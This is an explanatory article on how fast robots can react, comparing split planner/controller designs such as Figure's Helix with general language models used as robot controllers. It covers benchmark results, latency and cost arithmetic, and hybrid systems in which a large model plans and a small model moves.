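A2C2 pairs a small, fast network with a large, slow one, and some developers design the whole robot model this way. Figure's *Helix* describes a humanoid whose 7-billion-parameter planner runs seven to nine times a second, condensing the camera images and the instruction into a list of numbers. An 80-million-parameter controller takes the latest list and the camera images as input and sends commands to the upper body 200 times a second, or 22 to 29 times for each planner update.

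The two networks run on separate chips inside the robot, so neither has to wait for the other. The planner's output is always slightly out of date, so Figure trains the controller with the same delay. The training version of RTC uses a similar idea.

Helix 02 adds a third network for balance and contact. It has 10 million parameters, and its only inputs are joint positions and body motion. Figure trained it in more than 200,000 parallel simulations to imitate over 1,000 hours of human movement. The network replaced 109,504 lines of handwritten code.

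The networks' sizes suit their deadlines. The last column of the table below shows how long a computer with Jetson Thor's memory bandwidth would need to read each network's parameters once, at 16 bits each.

| Network | Parameters | Runs per second | Time available | Time to read the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner in Helix | 7 billion | 7 to 9 | 111 to 143 ms | 52 ms |
| Controller in Helix | 80 million | 200 | 5 ms | 0.6 ms |
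| Balance network in Helix 02 | 10 million | 1,000 | 1 ms | 0.07 ms |

A robot like this can react quickly only to what its small networks can handle. If a cup slips, the controller may be able to tighten the grip within a few milliseconds of receiving an image. If someone says "no, the other cup", the request has to go through the planner. If each planner run takes the whole interval between updates, the response could take up to two runs, or 220 to 290 ms. Black, Galliker and Levine also point out that such designs limit the size of the fast network and need their own training methods.

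*Acting While Understanding* splits existing robot models in a similar way. The part that produces movements keeps running, reusing the last description of the scene until the slower scene-understanding part has a new one. UniVLA gained much more from this than π0.5 because its scene-understanding part needed more computation.

A robot with fast control can still be slow at housework. Figure tested a later model, Helix 2.5, in 30 homes new to the robot. According to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), the robot tidied a room in about a minute and a half but took more than five minutes to fold four towels. Pretraining on Figure's large robotics dataset raised the model's success rate in unfamiliar settings from 9% to 56%. Changing the timing of its computations probably wouldn't produce as large a gain.

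### What only faster computing can give

Asynchronous methods can substitute for a faster chip when the goal is smooth motion around objects that stay still. If a robot uses 25 movements from each chunk of 50, real-time chunking (RTC) can keep it moving through a delay of up to 500 ms. If the delay is longer, the robot runs out of planned movements and has to stop or use longer chunks.

Techniques that keep a robot moving while it computes its next action can't replace faster computation when something unexpected happens. A ball in flight follows a fairly regular path, so a model could learn to aim ahead of it and make up for some of the model's delay. But the model can't anticipate a child suddenly reaching for the same cup as the robot. The robot has to process a new image before it can react, and only a faster chip, better software or a smaller network will shorten that step.

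Cheaper computing can also speed up a robot's reactions by letting developers run the model more often, even if each run takes just as long. If each robot needed one 23 ms run of π0.5 every 500 ms, up to 21 robots could share an H100. At the October rent of $2.74 an hour, each robot would cost about 13 cents an hour. It would take at least 273 ms to react on average, before any network delay or queueing. A robot with the chip to itself could start a new run every 40 ms and react in about 43 ms, but it would cost the full $2.74 an hour. If rents fell, more developers could afford that.

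## General-purpose language models as robot controllers

In 2026 general-purpose language models became good enough at moving robots to compete with specialised models such as π0.5. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra have beaten specialised models on several tests. But they are very slow. In one test, most language models took about half an hour to do tasks that a person operating a robot arm finished in 20 seconds. Even if the models computed instantly, the robot would take about twelve times as long as the person.

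### How a language model moves a robot

Developers first used language models to plan a robot's work. Google's SayCan system from 2022 could divide cleaning up a spill into steps such as finding a rag, but other software had to produce the movements. According to Williams, producing the movements turned out to be the harder part. In later systems, language models wrote programs for robots, often using functions that people had prepared. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* describes CaP-Agent0, which matched or beat human-written code on four of seven tasks using only low-level functions.

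Astra can work out the movements itself. It receives camera images and outputs the position the gripper should move to, and ordinary software calculates the joint angles, as 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) explains. In a widely shared video, Astra painted a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge this way with an arm that costs about $150. It took five tries, according to Williams.

*VICTR* (2026) describes the whole process in a pilot study with a two-armed robot. Before the first attempt, Astra wrote a program to send target positions to the arms 30 times a second and stop them when necessary for safety. For each attempt, Astra received the instruction, images from cameras on the robot's head and wrists, and the positions of the arms. It reasoned about the scene and submitted one to three seconds of movement. After the program carried out the movement, Astra received new images and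 planned the next one.

The robot doesn't use new images while it moves or while Astra computes. If Astra takes ten seconds to plan two seconds of movement, the robot could take 22 seconds to respond to a sliding cup, by the formula given earlier for π0's longest reaction time. The corresponding time for π0 is 0.65 seconds.

How well a language model controls a robot depends heavily on how developers connect the two. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) gave language models several kinds of control, from direct motor commands to higher-level instructions. Performance depended strongly on the connection, according to *JustRUA* (2026), a later study of how to connect Astra. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) tested Astra on a two-armed robot for the data company Toloka. Astra succeeded in 25% of attempts at an easy test when it chose from a list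 of ready-made movements described in text, but in 90% of attempts at a harder test when it worked from camera images. Conventional control software succeeded in 30% of attempts at the harder test.

Information about earlier movements also saves time. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that, in one experiment, removing feedback on how far each movement had missed its target raised the average number of planning decisions from 16.7 to 35.6 and the average time from 32.5 to 58.3 minutes. The success rate fell from 90% to 80%. Without a record of past actions, the robot could pick up a block but sometimes kept repeating the same failed attempt to put it down.

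### How much faster computing could help

The half-hour figure comes from AA-Robotics v0.1, a set of eight tasks on a real robot arm that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis published in October 2026. GPT-6 Astra cost $16.36 per task and spent only 13% of its time moving the arm. Twenty seconds of work by a person paid $20 an hour would cost about 11 cents.

If Astra took half an hour per task, as most of the models did, it spent about 26 minutes computing and 4 minutes moving. The table shows what would happen if the computing became faster but the movements did not.

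| Speed of computing | Computing | Moving | Total | Compared with a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | 26 min | 3.9 min | 30 min | 90 times as long |
| 10 times as fast | 2.6 min | 3.9 min | 6.5 min | 20 times |
| 100 times as fast | 0.3 min | 3.9 min | 4.2 min | 12 times |
| Instant | 0 | 3.9 min | 3.9 min | 12 times |

The first tenfold speed-up would save more than 23 minutes, and the second would save only a little over two. The arm's motors can't explain the remaining four minutes, because the person used an arm too and needed only 20 seconds. More likely, the model makes extra movements, such as small corrections and repeated grasps. A model that estimated distances more accurately would need fewer of these, which would also save the computing time before each one.

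These models are far too slow to control walking in real time. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026), Astra controlled a simulated robot's walking for 30 seconds. This took 250 calls to the model, averaging 39.86 seconds each, or about 2 hours and 46 minutes in total. The simulator froze the robot during each call. A real robot would have fallen over, since it would need an answer every 0.12 seconds, about 330 times as fast.

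Closing that gap with faster chips would require a 330-fold gain, which would take about 12 years for arithmetic speed and 28 years for memory bandwidth at the rates Del Sozzo and colleagues measured for Nvidia's data-centre chips. Bandwidth matters more here because Astra has to generate its reasoning and answer before the robot can move. A smaller model, shorter reasoning or fewer calls could reduce the delay much sooner. There is also little reason to use a huge model for balance, which networks with a million parameters already control well.

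### Good at the piano, bad at laundry

In November, Artificial Analysis tested language models on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduces the test, AA-Robotics-Sim v0.1. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task ten times, each time in a new room with different lighting and layout.

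GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, compared with 43 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 41 for GPT-6.2 Sol, another OpenAI model. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor. Every model could walk the robot to a given place.

Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes. No model finished a laundry episode with even one item in the washing machine. The successful tasks mostly involve rigid objects in predictable places, whereas a shirt changes shape when the robot picks it up.

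Real robots show the same weakness with precise contact. In tests that 机器之心 describes, GPT-6 Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. Both tasks begin with picking up an object, but only the bowl is wide enough to allow an error of a centimetre or two in placing it.

These skills are improving quickly. The robotics company XDOF runs a test called Ember-0, in which two-armed robots attempt 16 real tasks 30 times each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2%, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model was the first to tie a knot in a rope and the first to unfold a T-shirt, a task other models had failed in all 143 valid attempts.

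### What the last few successes cost

Developers can often save far more by using a model in a simpler way than by waiting for cheaper chips. *单任务要花36美元成本，OpenAI这机器人路线能走通吗？* (数码选购课, 2026) reports results from Astranomy, an Nvidia study of Astra on simulated tasks. Astra did best as an agent, succeeding in 74.8% of attempts, 23.8 percentage points more than the best specialised model, but each success used 30.9 million tokens and cost about $36.40. In a simpler arrangement, where each request to the model was independent, Astra succeeded in 66.3% of attempts at $1.96 per success.

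If those costs include failed attempts, an attempt cost about $27 with the agent and $1.30 with separate requests. Over 100 attempts, the agent would produce eight or nine more successes and cost about $2,600 more, or roughly $300 per extra success. Where a failed attempt does no damage, retrying with separate requests would be much cheaper.

The simple version used about 190 times fewer tokens but cost only about 19 times less. Much of the agent's input was probably repeated text and images, which providers charge less to process a second time. Token counts can therefore overstate the price difference between two ways of controlling a robot.

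### Will robots be ten times faster within a year?

Playground, which sells evaluations of robot models, combines the results of many tests in its Robot Intelligence Index. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) uses the hardest tasks in RoboDojo-RC, a test with real robots. The best language model finishes about one in ten of these tasks, and each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115. The company projects that if progress since September continued for another year, the best language model would finish nine in ten, at about 3 minutes and $12 per completed task.

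The projection changes only the robot's success rate, not its speed or the cost of each attempt. The time per completed task includes all the failed attempts. If failures take as long as successes, 30 minutes per completed task at a 10% success rate means about 3 minutes per attempt. Each attempt costs about $11.50.

| Hard tasks finished | Time per attempt | Time per completed task | Cost per completed task |
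|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10, as now | 3 min | 30 min | $115 |
| 1 in 4, at the pace of the past two years | 3 min | 12 min | $46 |
| 9 in 10, at the pace since September | 3 min | 3.3 min | $13 |
| All | 3 min | 3 min | $11.50 |

*Calculated from Playground's rounded figures, so the third row differs slightly from its own projection.*

A successful attempt takes about three minutes today and would take just as long a year from now. Playground says the gain would come purely from fewer failures, and once the model succeeds nine times in ten, reducing failures further can save only another 10%.

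The projected success rate is much less certain than the arithmetic. Playground rates models by their odds of outscoring π0 on the same test. For two years, the best model's odds doubled about every five months, but since September they have doubled about every five weeks. Much of the recent rise came from two releases in November. The best model's odds had stayed near 20 to 1 until Claude Fable 5.2 raised them to 50 to 1 and GPT-6.2 Astra raised them to 104 to 1, within eight days.

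GPT-6.2 Astra's rating is 382 points higher than its coding ability would predict, which in this index means about nine times the odds. Playground believes this is because AI companies have started training their language models specifically for robots, though it acknowledges that public results can't confirm this. If Playground is right, the first round of such training may have brought the easiest gains, and the next could bring smaller ones.

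The Ember-0 results support a real jump between the two versions of Astra, since XDOF found one on its own robots, but they don't show that similar jumps will continue for a year. Going from one success in ten to nine in ten multiplies the odds of success by 81, while the slower pace requires only tripling them. A forecast between 3 and 12 minutes per completed task seems reasonable, but three months of data can't narrow it much.

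The projection also leaves out cheaper and faster models, which could lower both figures further. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol costs less than a quarter as much per task as GPT-6 Astra on a general set of tests and scores only one point lower, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). The savings might be smaller for robot control, because a cheaper model that failed more often would need more attempts.

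### Astra plans and a smaller model moves

A robot can avoid most of the delay if it uses the language model only for decisions that need it. Chen, Fang and Liu (2026), in *Can Astra Solve RoboMME without Breaking the Bank?*, combined three models in a simulator:

- GPT-6 Astra chooses the next subtask, such as picking up the cube at a certain point in the image.
- π0.5 carries it out in chunks of 16 movements, and uses new images for each chunk.
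- A monitor with 4 billion parameters checks after each chunk whether the subtask is finished.

Astra runs again only when the monitor detects a completed subtask or one of a few special events. Figure's Helix also has a slow planner and a fast controller, but its planner runs all the time.

The test, RoboMME, has 16 tasks that require memory. In some, the robot has to find an object after someone has covered it and moved the cover. The instruction and current image aren't enough, so Astra also receives earlier images and a list of completed subtasks.

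| System | Success rate |
|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 17.9% |
| Best earlier system without outside help | 44.5% |
| Astra, π0.5 and the monitor | 79.1% |
| Robot model given the correct subtasks by the simulator | 84.1% |

The last row suggests that better planning alone would add only about five percentage points. Fixing most of the remaining failures would require a better controller, or at least a better way of passing it instructions. Chen and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement over earlier systems comes from Astra's reasoning, the stored images or the monitor, because the systems differ in several ways and the team did not test its own system with a part removed.

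An average episode took 80.84 seconds and 3.63 calls to Astra. The robot carried out 24.62 chunks per episode, so calling Astra before each one would have taken almost seven times as many calls. Chen and colleagues also left at least 20 seconds between calls. At that spacing, 3.63 calls take at least 53 seconds from first to last, and 24.62 calls would take almost eight minutes. Much of the 81 seconds therefore comes from the gaps between calls, and a faster version of Astra would not shorten that part of the episode unless the developers also reduced the minimum gap.

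The simulator also paused while Astra computed. In most episodes of early trials without this pause, π0.5 used all 1,300 of its allowed steps before Astra answered. A real robot could wait in place, as robots running π0 once did. That would work for a cube on a table, but not for one on a moving conveyor belt.

Two tasks accounted for about half the failures. In one, the robot had to press a button when a moving cube passed a target for, say, the third time, and it succeeded in only 9 of 50 attempts. Astra's computing speed can't explain these failures, because the cube stopped whenever Astra was working. In the other, the robot had to insert a peg. It again succeeded in 9 of 50 attempts, and it failed mostly because it ran out of time. Chen and colleagues have not determined whether the plan, the monitor or the movement was at fault.

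The Galbot Team found that a hybrid of Astra and π0.5 also saves computation. Astra used 1.13 billion tokens over 50 attempts when it controlled the robot alone, and 625 million over 50 attempts with π0.5, which is 45% less. The hybrid succeeded in 48% of its attempts, so it still used about 26 million tokens per success.

*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) divides the work differently, by giving whole tasks to one model or the other. The system competed in the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest in simulated homes, with Astra handling 14 tasks and a trained robot model handling the rest. On those 14, Astra's average score was 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the robot model. The developers had chosen tasks on which the robot model did badly, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model is better overall. It does show that the two models fail at different things, which makes combining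 them worthwhile.

### Will general models replace specialised ones?

Chong Zhang, a PhD student at ETH Zurich quoted by Williams, thinks a single large model could both reason well and produce good movements. Playground's index has moved in that direction, with language models now in the top two places and nine of the ten best models having appeared within the past three months. A general model also brings knowledge that a robot company would struggle to collect. In one test that 机器之心 describes, Astra was given a video of a person doing a new task and then did the task with a robot arm on the first try.

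Zeyu Shen, a PhD student at Princeton, told Williams that Astra would not take over all of robotics. It is too slow and reacts poorly to sudden changes. It is also too large to run on a robot, so the robot would need a small model of its own in case the internet connection failed.

Specialised models are still better at movement itself. *VICTR* found that Astra reasons and plans well but that robot-specific models are better at physical execution. In RoboColiseum, a simulated test that 新智元 describes, four leading language models beat specialised ones at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to Paimon, a specialised model, at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. One language model recognised a pan but gripped it badly, and lifted it properly only after being instructed to hold the handles.

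Progress in language models could remove that advantage, since GPT-6.2 Astra has already learned to unfold a T-shirt, but Shen's objection about speed would remain. Several of the best results come from simulators that pause until the model responds, so a model can lead a ranking even if it is too slow to catch a moving object. For slow, varied jobs where nothing moves, such as sorting samples in a laboratory overnight, a general model might replace a specialised one as soon as it is reliable and cheap enough. A robot working near people must react within a fraction of a second, so a small, fast controller looks necessary for years, whatever model does the planning.

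An AI company, rather than a robotics company, could build the small controller by training it on a large model's successful attempts, much as developers distil language models. Williams expects developers to use Astra to build simulations and produce training data. Language models can already do some of a robot engineer's work. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7, working alone, completed a set of robot-dog tasks about 20 times as fast as the fastest human team had less than a year earlier, although it still had trouble moving a beach ball precisely.
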